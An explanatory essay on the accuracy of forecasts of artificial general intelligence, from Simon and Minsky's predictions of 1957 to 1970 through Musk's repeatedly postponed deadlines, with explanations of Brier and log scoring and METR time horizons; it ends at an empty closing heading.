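# How accurate AI developers' forecasts of near-term general intelligence have been

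## What a forecast of general intelligence claims and how it is scored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans do. People who build AI have predicted its arrival since the 1950s, and the heads of today's leading AI companies often give dates only a few years off. Some of those dates have now passed, but the forecasts are hard to check because few forecasters said exactly what would happen, by when, and how likely they thought it was.

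A checkable forecast has four parts: an event, a deadline, a probability, and a judge or rule to decide whether the event happened. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on a podcast that AGI was "probably a handful of years away". He described AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, but he gave no test for telling when a system has them and named no one to judge. A handful of years could end in 2028 or in 2032, and "probably" could mean 55 percent or 90. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off*, which collected this remark and several like it, pointed out that such timing is convenient because a few years is close enough to excite people and far enough away that most of them will have forgotten the promise when it falls due.

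A bet from the same year is much easier to check. Jessica Taylor, who writes on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, recorded it in a yearly collection of AI forecasts. Michael Druggan pays $1,000 if the mathematician Daniel Litt says on 31 December 2030 that AI has not produced any interesting mathematical research, and receives $1,000 if Litt says it has. "Interesting" is about as vague as "general intelligence", but the bet can be settled because it has a fixed date and a named judge. Since the stakes are even, Druggan probably puts his chance of winning above 50 percent.

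A forecast's resolution criterion is the observable condition that decides whether it came true. Even careful forecasters can leave it out when the subject is AGI. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with predictions that are meant to be checkable within a year, each with a named event, a threshold and a deadline, but one of its nine predictions for 2027 consists only of the words "AGI 2027".

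### OpenAI's definition

The best-known attempt at a criterion is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is more concrete than "human-level intelligence" because statisticians already measure the wages and output of work. It is still hard to check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, notes that the wording leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means.

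"Most" could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid, which would give different dates. A system confined to a computer could qualify much sooner if physical work is excluded, because including it would require capable robots. The definition also doesn't specify whether AI must beat the typical worker or the best one, or whether it must do so at a competitive price. The "economically valuable" work that AI has to master also changes as AI improves, because a task's market value tends to fall when software does it almost for free.

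It is also unclear where AI has to outperform people. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capable system first exists, probably inside the company that made it, then businesses use it, and then the effects appear in productivity or employment. In American factories, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the early adoption of electricity. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. The choice of target can matter more than any disagreement about technology. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for an even chance was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour.

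OpenAI has not made the wording more precise since. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), repeated the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone but did not say what would count as AGI.

### Verdicts, and words that stand in for numbers

Each forecast gets one of four verdicts. It is a **hit** if the event happened by the deadline and a **miss** if the deadline passed without it. It is **open** if the event has not happened and the deadline has not passed. It is **undecidable** if its wording is too loose for fair-minded readers to agree on a verdict.

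Some graders add a "partial" category for forecasts that were nearly right. The State of AI Report does this, and its 69 graded predictions include 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48 percent counting only full hits and 57 percent with half credit for partials. Half credit seems a poor fit for AGI dates, where timing is the whole claim. In 2023 the report predicted that some group would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. No one had by the deadline, though it happened later. That forecast is a miss, and it is useful to record how late the event came.

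The part most often missing from a forecast is the probability. Forecasters tend to use a word instead, and some words commit them to more than others. "Could" commits them to almost nothing. The careers charity 80,000 Hours wrote that by 2028 "we could reach" AI models able to complete projects lasting several weeks on their own, a statement that stays true even if no such model appears. "Expect" normally means more than 50 percent, but people use it for both 55 and 95 percent. "Confident" suggests something higher, though Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, softened it in January 2025 when he said he was "relatively confident" that within two or three years AI would gradually become better than people at almost everything. Conditions also reduce what a forecaster is committed to. A forecast of what AI will do if present trends continue neither succeeds nor fails if those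 trends break.

How much a failed forecast counts against a forecaster depends on the probability they gave. Someone who gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2028 gives it the same chance of not arriving by then, so one such failure is very weak evidence against them. Probability forecasts are better judged by their calibration over many cases. Calibration Ledger's *Methodology* explains that a well-calibrated source is right 70 percent of the time when it gives 70 percent. If ten unrelated forecasts at 50 percent all failed, that would be strong evidence of poor calibration, because a calibrated forecaster would have such a run only about once in a thousand times. At 90 percent, a single failure is stronger evidence than at 50 percent, because a calibrated forecaster would be wrong only one time in ten.

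No such run exists for AGI, because it can arrive for the first time only once. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The practical substitute is to look at forecasts of nearer and narrower milestones, but Sarma and colleagues caution that skill on short-term questions may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

### Two scores

When a forecaster does give a number, two standard scores turn it into a measure of accuracy. The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced the simpler one in 1950 for weather forecasts. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

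(*p* − *o*)²

A lower score is better. If a forecaster gives an event a 90 percent chance and it doesn't happen, the score is 0.9 squared, or 0.81. A 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many forecasts, so anyone who averages above 0.25 would have done better to say 50 percent every time.

Exaggeration worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. If the true chance of an event is *q*, the expected score for a forecast of *p* is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*. If the true chance is 70 percent, a forecast of 70 percent has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent and 0.30 for a forecast of 100 percent.

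The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. The score is zero for a correct forecast made with certainty and negative otherwise, so here higher is better. These invented cases show how the two scores compare:

| Probability given to the event | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it fails | Log score if it happens | Log score if it fails |
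|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | −3.32 | −0.15 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.15 | −3.32 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −6.64 |

The Brier and log scores differ mainly at the extremes. Raising a forecast from 90 to 99 percent for an event that doesn't happen adds little to the Brier score but doubles the log score. A wrong forecast made with total certainty gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log score. Taylor's collection includes a 2025 forecast that there was "zero chance" of AGI not arriving by the end of 2026. Taken literally, that forecast would receive an infinite log score if it failed, which no later success could offset.

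Bits are most useful for comparing two people who forecast the same things. Suppose Ann gives 90 percent to each of three unrelated events and Ben gives 50 percent to each. The first two don't happen and the third does. For each event that didn't happen, Ben gave the actual outcome 50 percent and Ann gave it 10, so Ben gains 2.32 bits on Ann, the base-2 logarithm of five. Ann gains 0.85 bits on Ben for the third event. Ben finishes 3.8 bits ahead, so the results were about 14 times as likely under his probabilities as under Ann's. A reader who started out thinking either was equally likely to be the better guide should now favour Ben by about 14 to 1.

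*Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond*, from the public forecasting platform Metaculus, describes comparing track records as a problem with no standard solution, partly because questions overlap. If two forecasts both depend on the same model release, adding up the bits counts one surprise twice. Most developers also never gave a probability, so their scores depend partly on a guess about what they meant. A failed forecast made with "confident" gets a Brier score of 0.49 if the word means 70 percent and 0.90 if it means 95 percent.

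### Time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled professionals on software tasks and estimates how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the model itself usually finishes several times faster than a person would. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly well-specified problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day of anybody's job.

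The measure gives forecasters a number to predict. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits Ajeya Cotra's forecast, made on 14 January 2026, of the longest 50 percent horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. The forecast specifies an event, a deadline and a spread of probabilities, with METR's measurements deciding the outcome. By early March it looked too slow to Cotra because a single new model had raised the leading estimate from about five hours to about twelve.

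Even this forecast is hard to score, because the statistical range around the twelve-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than the whole span of Cotra's forecast, and METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new suite includes much longer tasks, and that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That is roughly 40 hours, the top of Cotra's range.

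The exact horizon is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times, no larger than the ordinary spread between people, would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. But the time the horizon takes to double changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. A doubling may not represent the same progress everywhere on the scale, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

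### Why counts of hits mislead

A simpler method is to count hits and misses. On 4 September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 11 forecasts, of which five had settled, with one hit and four misses. The hit was a forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code. Taylor's review had similar results. Of 11 forecasts about 2025, nine were false or mostly false, one was partly correct and one was correct. Eight of the nine failed forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. The correct one came from Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the companies' claims.

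Five settled forecasts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If the Ledger had picked its five at random from a large pool, one hit would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to about 70 percent.

The site's stated aim is to log the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be bold, so its sample is not random. Taylor acknowledges the same bias, noting that people who make notable forecasts about the near future are more likely to believe that AI will soon be impressive. Someone who privately and correctly expected modest progress in 2025 probably left no forecast to collect. As a remedy, one commenter on Taylor's review suggested a program to gather and grade every empirical prediction by the hundred or so most influential voices on AI. The State of AI Report's 48 percent is no fairer a benchmark, because the report chooses its own claims, gives them one-year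 deadlines and grades them itself.

The grading rule can also change the result. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training radiologists. The Ledger counts this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023. That growth is a good reason to reject his advice, but it does not show that his prediction about the software's performance was wrong.

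Deadlines create a second bias, which would remain even if the collection were complete. All five of the Ledger's settled forecasts had target dates of 2021 or 2025, while the open ones run from 2027 into the 2030s. Forecasts with short deadlines settle first, and they come from the people who expect AGI soonest. Suppose ten people forecast AGI, five of them within one year and five within ten, and it arrives in year six. A count in year three would give five settled forecasts, all misses, while a count of the same ten forecasts in year seven would give five hits and five misses.

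Forecasts that AGI will take a long time have the opposite problem. A prediction that something will happen by 2035 can be scored as a hit on any day before then, but as a miss only when 2035 is over. The reverse is true of a prediction that it will not happen. In 2024 Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, put human-level AI about a decade away, and the Ledger lists his forecast as open. It could be proved too cautious as early as next year, but it can't be scored as correct until the 2030s.

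## The forecasts of Simon, Newell and Minsky, 1957 to 1970

Some of the earliest dated forecasts about AI come from a banquet speech that Herbert Simon gave to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Simon had written some of the first AI programs with Allen Newell. The published text, Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), makes four predictions for the following ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music in which critics found "considerable aesthetic value". Most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or qualitative statements about how such programs behave.

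All four predictions are of events that would happen by November 1967. None has a probability attached, and only the chess forecast has an obvious way to check whether it came true.

| Forecast for November 1967 | Verdict | When it came true |
|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | Miss | 1997 |
| Important new theorem | Miss | Between 1996 and 2026, depending on what counts as important |
| Music that critics value | Undecidable | No agreed date |
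| Psychological theories as programs | Miss on the plain reading | Not yet |

The chess forecast came true after 40 years instead of ten. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) dates this to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. An early candidate for the theorem is the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved in 1996. Its importance is arguable, but the proofs found with AI in 2026 are clearly important.

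The music forecast is too vague to grade. Simon told the audience that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing, and that a competent judge found the results aesthetically interesting, so on a generous reading the forecast had nearly come true before he made it. The psychology forecast is easier to grade because "most" implies a count, and most psychologists did not write their theories as programs in 1967 and don't today. But its second half also allows statements about programs, and a theory that treats memory as storage and retrieval might pass as one.

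*Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) reports a 1994 interview in which Simon maintained that every forecast except the one about chess had come true. *General AI and the principle of optimism* (Acquisition Talk, 2019), a blog post on military planning, says the opposite, that only the chess forecast had come true, and that it did so late.

Simon and Newell also predicted, much more broadly, that in a "visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". This is close to a forecast of AGI, but it has no date and can't be judged right or wrong. The mathematician Richard Bellman replied in March 1958 with a joking Principle of Optimism for would-be prophets: "Never make negative predictions." The joke fits this broad claim better than the other four predictions, because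 a prediction that machines will eventually do something can never be proven wrong, whereas a prediction that they never will can be disproven at any time.

### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon put dates on the broad claim in a 1960 essay about whether machines would manage corporations. He wrote that machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do" within twenty years (by 1980). He also wrote that the technical means to replace people in every function of an organisation were "much less than twenty-five years" away (before 1985), and that it would be surprising if computers did not match the brain's problem-solving within a decade (by 1970). None of the three forecasts came true by its deadline.

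Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original texts for the funder Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the essay also predicts that people would keep an advantage in many jobs. But Simon was writing about comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever is relatively better at it. If a computer is a thousand times faster than a bookkeeper but only a hundred times faster than a stenographer, then by Simon's reasoning firms should employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though the machine is better at both jobs. People can therefore keep their jobs even if machines can do everything, so the prediction about jobs does little to weaken the technical forecast. Only Simon's view that machines were much further from replacing eyes, hands and legs is hard to reconcile with "any work".

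The essay was badly wrong about what machines would be able to do, but its economic forecast was much more accurate. Simon expected people to move out of routine tasks and into maintenance, design, management and personal service, and Langlois judged four decades later that this forecast had held up remarkably well.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, was more careful at first. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". The word "may" makes this forecast nearly impossible to prove wrong. By 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. Computers of that time could play chess at the highest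 level but could not hold an ordinary conversation, so the forecast was wrong. "Convinced" suggests a high probability, and at 90 percent the Brier score would be 0.81.

### The quotation in Life magazine

The most extreme forecast from the period may not be genuine. In November 1970 Life magazine published Brad Darrach's article about Shakey, an experimental robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The machine would then teach itself and reach genius level within months.

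Minsky denied the quotation when it appeared, wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 called it "made up". Muehlhauser found good reasons to distrust the article. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could travel about the moon for months, when it could barely travel down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said the team never demonstrated anything during the visits.

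Minsky's denial isn't conclusive. He later claimed to have shared the view of John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that success could take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981. However, three to eight years is far shorter than the "generation" Minsky had predicted in print three years earlier, and the only evidence that he made the shorter forecast is an unreliable article. It should therefore not count as one of his failed forecasts.

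### Why the early programs misled their makers

Simon and Newell based their forecasts on working programs. According to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, their Logic Theorist, written with J. C. Shaw, had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a standard work of logic. Other programs could tell a letter O from a letter A, design small electric motors to a customer's specification, and play a fair game of checkers. Simon warned the audience that successful examples were "still very few".

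The Logic Theorist relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out promising steps so a program doesn't have to try every possibility. Simon and Newell believed that people use heuristics too, including on "ill-structured" problems such as drafting a sick-leave policy, where no formula defines a good answer. If so, a method that worked in logic might work almost anywhere. Many early researchers had a similar hope for chess. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, they thought that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human intellect.

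One obstacle was that the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the length of a problem. If there are *b* options at each step, a search *d* steps deep has to consider

*b*<sup>*d*</sup>

sequences. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves. Looking four moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, gives about 1.5 million sequences, and looking eight ahead gives about 2.3 trillion. A computer 1.5 million times faster can therefore look only four moves further. A heuristic that cuts 35 options to five reduces the eight-move search to about 390,000 sequences, but it fails whenever the right move is not among the five.

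The growth is barely noticeable on small problems, such as a short proof in logic. A 1982 Fortune article, which Muehlhauser quotes, used the term "first-step fallacy" for the resulting mistake, in which people saw a simple program work and took it for the beginning of a useful thinking machine.

The other obstacle was that the programs of the 1960s lacked everyday knowledge. Langlois gives the example of making a midnight snack, which is easy for a person because experience rules out nearly all the logically possible but irrelevant options. Translation also required such knowledge, in addition to dictionaries and grammar. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that first-rate translation would probably require some notion of what the text meant, and that this step might take some time. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that nobody had achieved machine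 translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect.

Chess was a poor stand-in for general intelligence. Deep Blue relied heavily on fast search, and its victory brought machines no closer to doing everyday tasks such as making a snack.

### What other computer scientists expected

Some contemporaries of Simon and Minsky were less optimistic. In the same 1963 article, Shannon put machines smarter than people "a long way in the future". At a panel discussion in 1961, after McCarthy and Minsky had argued for more optimism, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long everyone would have to wait, and asked, "Will I live so long?" The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a detailed critique in 1965. Muehlhauser had expected to find it weak but concluded that it was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

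The best evidence of wider opinion is a poll that the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27 percent expected this within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50 years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives lower percentages, but they add up to only 62 and are probably numbers of people.

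The poll dates from 1972, so the 20-year forecasts failed in 1992. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that events had not yet contradicted almost three quarters of the answers. By most accounts, AI still fell short of adult human ability in 2022, so the 20-to-50-year forecasts failed too. A majority of respondents were therefore too optimistic, although the largest single group, which had answered more than 50 years, was right.

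This is still a much better record than Simon's or Minsky's, though the comparison isn't quite fair. Michie's respondents had seen fifteen years of slow progress that Simon had not seen in 1957. They also answered privately, and nobody asked how confident they were. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that Michie's paper says little about the method, and that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll. Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on the question until 2005, though several have followed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that in one of these, from 2019, researchers gave even odds of human-level AI by 2060.

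### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the popular joke that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, had collected 257 predictions from the literature since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range and the median expert's answer in a survey, and he kept the date unchanged if the forecast was for somewhat weaker or stronger AI.

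Of the 62 predictions that the study attributed to experts, 21 (34 percent) gave a date 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made, as did 13 of the 33 attributed to non-experts (39 percent). If people had spread their forecasts evenly over the next 75 years, only about 13 percent would have landed in those ten years. The joke is therefore partly right, although nearly two thirds of the predictions fell elsewhere. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. The evidence for this was weak, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

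The study became best known for its mistaken finding that experts and non-experts made the same predictions. AI Impacts, in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, traced the mistake to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column recorded how a forecaster had reached a date, not whether the forecaster was an expert. "Expert authority" meant roughly that the date rested on an expert's unexplained judgement. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others counted as both experts and non-experts, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert, and Darrach, the author of the Life article, counted as an expert.

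Armstrong then sorted the predictions by profession. The share falling 10 to 25 years ahead was 54 percent for people working specifically on AGI, 47 percent for futurists, 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for everyone else. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives a median date of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. These data aren't enough to tell whether AGI researchers predict earlier dates because they know more about AGI or because they chose the work already thinking it was close.

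Choosing a single year for each forecast mattered less. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports median dates of 2033 and 2037 under two other readings of the same statements, compared with 2030 in the original.

A more serious problem is that, as Muehlhauser found, 46 of the 65 individual forecasts in the collection came from three groups: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The sample is therefore weak evidence about AI researchers in general, and even weaker evidence about those of the 1960s. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds that the six public predictions from before 1980 were more optimistic than later ones, while Michie's much larger group was not. One would expect this difference if optimists were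 more likely to publish a date.

### How much this says about current forecasts

The early failures are weaker evidence against today's forecasts than they seem. The forecasts came from a few people who all assumed that heuristic search would extend from logic to everything else. They all failed because that assumption was wrong, so counting each one separately would count the same error several times. Both of the obstacles that made them fail have also shrunk. Current models learn a great deal of everyday knowledge from text, and computers are vastly faster. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though unlikely, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser cites a comparison in which a 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times faster than that machine.

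Scepticism based on the early record has also been mistaken. In January 2019, less than four years before ChatGPT appeared, Acquisition Talk remarked that computers were said to be producing music and decent-looking literature but that no one seemed to read or listen to it.

Inferring general ability from narrow success is still a weak point in these forecasts. Simon and Newell extrapolated from theorem proving to management, and a forecaster who extrapolates from today's software benchmarks to all intellectual work has to make a similar assumption. METR's time horizons, for instance, are measured mostly on well-specified tasks, while Simon's hardest cases were ill-structured. Better evidence about tasks between these two kinds would make the assumption easier to test.

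Developers today who forecast only a year or two ahead can also find out much sooner than Simon could in 1957 whether their methods work. Armstrong and Sotala note that experts judge best when they soon find out whether they were right, and a ten-year forecast gives no such feedback for a decade. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date for a machine far beyond any human to about 1994. By the mid-1970s few experts still discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect.

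## Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and later founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. At least ten times since 2020, he has publicly predicted when AI will overtake people. Several of the dates he gave were only a year or two away, so some have passed. His best-known forecast was that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025.

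### The dates Musk gave

In July 2020, as The Independent reported, Musk said that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in "less than five years from now". At the end of May 2022, he gave a later date, saying he expected AGI by 2029, according to *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022). In 2023, according to Entrepreneur (2024), he said superintelligence was five to six years away, or 2028 to 2029.

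Inquirer's *Elon Musk: AI will be smarter than humans in 2025* (2024) quotes Musk's post from March 2024: "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." He added that by 2029 AI would probably be smarter than all humans combined. On 8 April he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that he expected AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", as quoted in Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Elsewhere in the interview he allowed more time, saying that AI smarter than the smartest human was "probably next year, within two years", according to HeraldLIVE's *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla's Musk* (2024).

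In June 2025, Musk spoke at a San Francisco event for students and recent graduates, which Y Combinator had announced in *Join us at AI Startup School*. Taylor recorded Musk saying there that digital superintelligence might come that year, and "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure". Musk defined it as "smarter than any human at anything".

Musk has made several more forecasts in 2026. In Davos on 22 January, he said that there might be AI "smarter than any human by the end of this year", and "no later than next year", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He added that AI would probably be smarter than all of humanity together by 2030 or 2031. In June, just after SpaceX sold shares to the public, he said that "money will stop being relevant at some point in the future" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*). That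 forecast can't be scored because it has no date. In July he told The Economist that AI would do any task better than a human within five years, according to Kommersant's *Илон Маск допустил, что способности ИИ превзойдут интеллект большинства людей* (2026).

On 31 August he again gave a short deadline, writing that AI would be superhuman at "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms)" by the end of 2027. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) takes this to include coding, research, writing, legal work and design. Three weeks later, Jin's *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (2026) reported a forecast that AI would surpass people in all fields by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest.

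### How far the deadline moved

On four occasions since 2024 Musk has given both a nearer date and a later one:

| Forecast made | Nearer date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | End of 2025 | April 2026 |
| June 2025 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
| January 2026 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
| September 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |

Over these 29 months, Musk pushed the nearer date back by 24 months and the later one by 32. His deadline has therefore slipped by about a year each year since 2024, though unevenly. Before that it moved in both directions, from 2025 to 2029 and back to 2025. His 2022 forecast of AGI by 2029 is still open and may turn out to be his most accurate.

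A forecaster can repeatedly postpone a date without forecasting badly. Someone who believes AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in any given year will name the next year again after each failure. Three failures in a row would have a one-in-eight chance if the yearly probability were 50 percent, and a one-in-a-thousand chance if it were 90 percent. Musk's wording went from "probably" to "for sure" as the 2025 deadline approached.

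The definition changed too. In 2024 AI only had to be smarter than any one person, while in June 2025 it had to be smarter "at anything", which is much harder. The August 2026 post dropped physical work, which made the target easier. Marcus (2026) argues in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk only moved the date in August, from 2025 to 2027. The date did move, but being superhuman at everything digital is also a different target from being smarter than any one human. The September forecast is harder to interpret because Musk was replying to the AI researcher François Chollet, who had predicted that nearly every science would become a branch of computer science. Musk may therefore have meant fields of science when he wrote "all fields".

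Musk's forecasts about self-driving cars have a similar history. In a 2022 open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus called Musk's record on precise timelines "spotty" and gave examples going back to 2015. Wadhwa and Marcus pointed out that the self-driving taxis he had promised were still missing in 2022. By January 2026 Tesla had a robotaxi service, years late and in a few cities. Musk told the Davos audience that self-driving was "essentially a solved problem" and that the service would be "very, very widespread" in the United States by the end of the year. If his AI forecasts are similar, they are more reliable about what is coming than about when it will arrive.

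Marcus suspects a financial motive, since bold forecasts can raise the price of Musk's shares. Musk gave a different reason at the end of the Davos interview, saying that for quality of life it is better to be "an optimist and wrong rather than a pessimist and right". Either motive would make his predicted dates earlier.

### Scoring the 2025 deadline

"Smarter than any human" can be read loosely or strictly. The loose reading is that AI is better than any one person at most tasks, though a surgeon might still be better at surgery. The strict reading is that AI is better than every person at every task. Musk probably meant something close to the loose reading in 2024, because he gave a separate, later date for AI smarter than all humans combined. His 2025 definition fits the strict reading.

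On the strict reading, the forecast was clearly wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions written by specialists in many fields. According to Taylor's review, the best score at the end of 2025 was 37.2 percent, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Specialists had supplied the answers, so some people could do better than the model on many of the questions it got wrong. AI also didn't solve any of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, although one forecaster had given it a 60 percent chance of doing so.

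The loose reading is less clear. No single person knows enough subjects to do well on Humanity's Last Exam, so the best models were probably already better than any individual at answering exam questions. A Google DeepMind model also scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI Forecast Ledger records as gold-medal standard. Some weaknesses that critics had expected to last were gone. In 2023 Taylor guessed that models would still fail at puzzles that are easy for people, such as writing a 20-word sequence with certain repetitions, and later marked the guess false.

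But models were much worse at long pieces of work. METR's leading estimate at the start of 2026 was a 50 percent time horizon of about five hours, while a competent professional can keep a project going for months. Models also couldn't do physical work without a capable robot. The forecast was arguably right about exam questions but wrong about most of what people do for a living. Musk never said which tasks counted, so the forecast can't be settled on the loose reading, though it was closer to wrong than right. Taylor called it "mostly false" and cited the unevenness of AI's abilities as a reason for caution.

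If "probably" means 70 percent, the missed forecast has a Brier score of 0.49 on the strict reading, which is poor but not disastrous.

### What is left of the 2026 deadline

Musk's June 2025 forecast, "next year for sure", expires on 31 December 2026. As of 5 December it could still come true, but Musk no longer seems to expect it to. In a post on 31 August he predicted superhuman performance on digital tasks at the end of 2027, and in July he had said AI would do any task better than a human within five years.

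On the strict reading, which Musk's own definition requires, the forecast is almost certain to fail. It fails if anyone still does a single task better than AI, and people still do many physical tasks better. Even if "digital" rules those out, Marcus noted in September that models still make things up and that the best human writers produce novels and articles worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. If "for sure" means 99 percent, a miss would have a Brier score of 0.98, twice as bad as the score for the 2025 forecast.

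On the loose reading, the forecast is much easier to defend than it was a year ago. Models can now complete software tasks that take a person about a working week, and they have proved important theorems. One could reasonably argue that AI is better than any one person at most tasks done on a computer, or reasonably disagree because people still manage some long projects better.

### The bets Musk did not take

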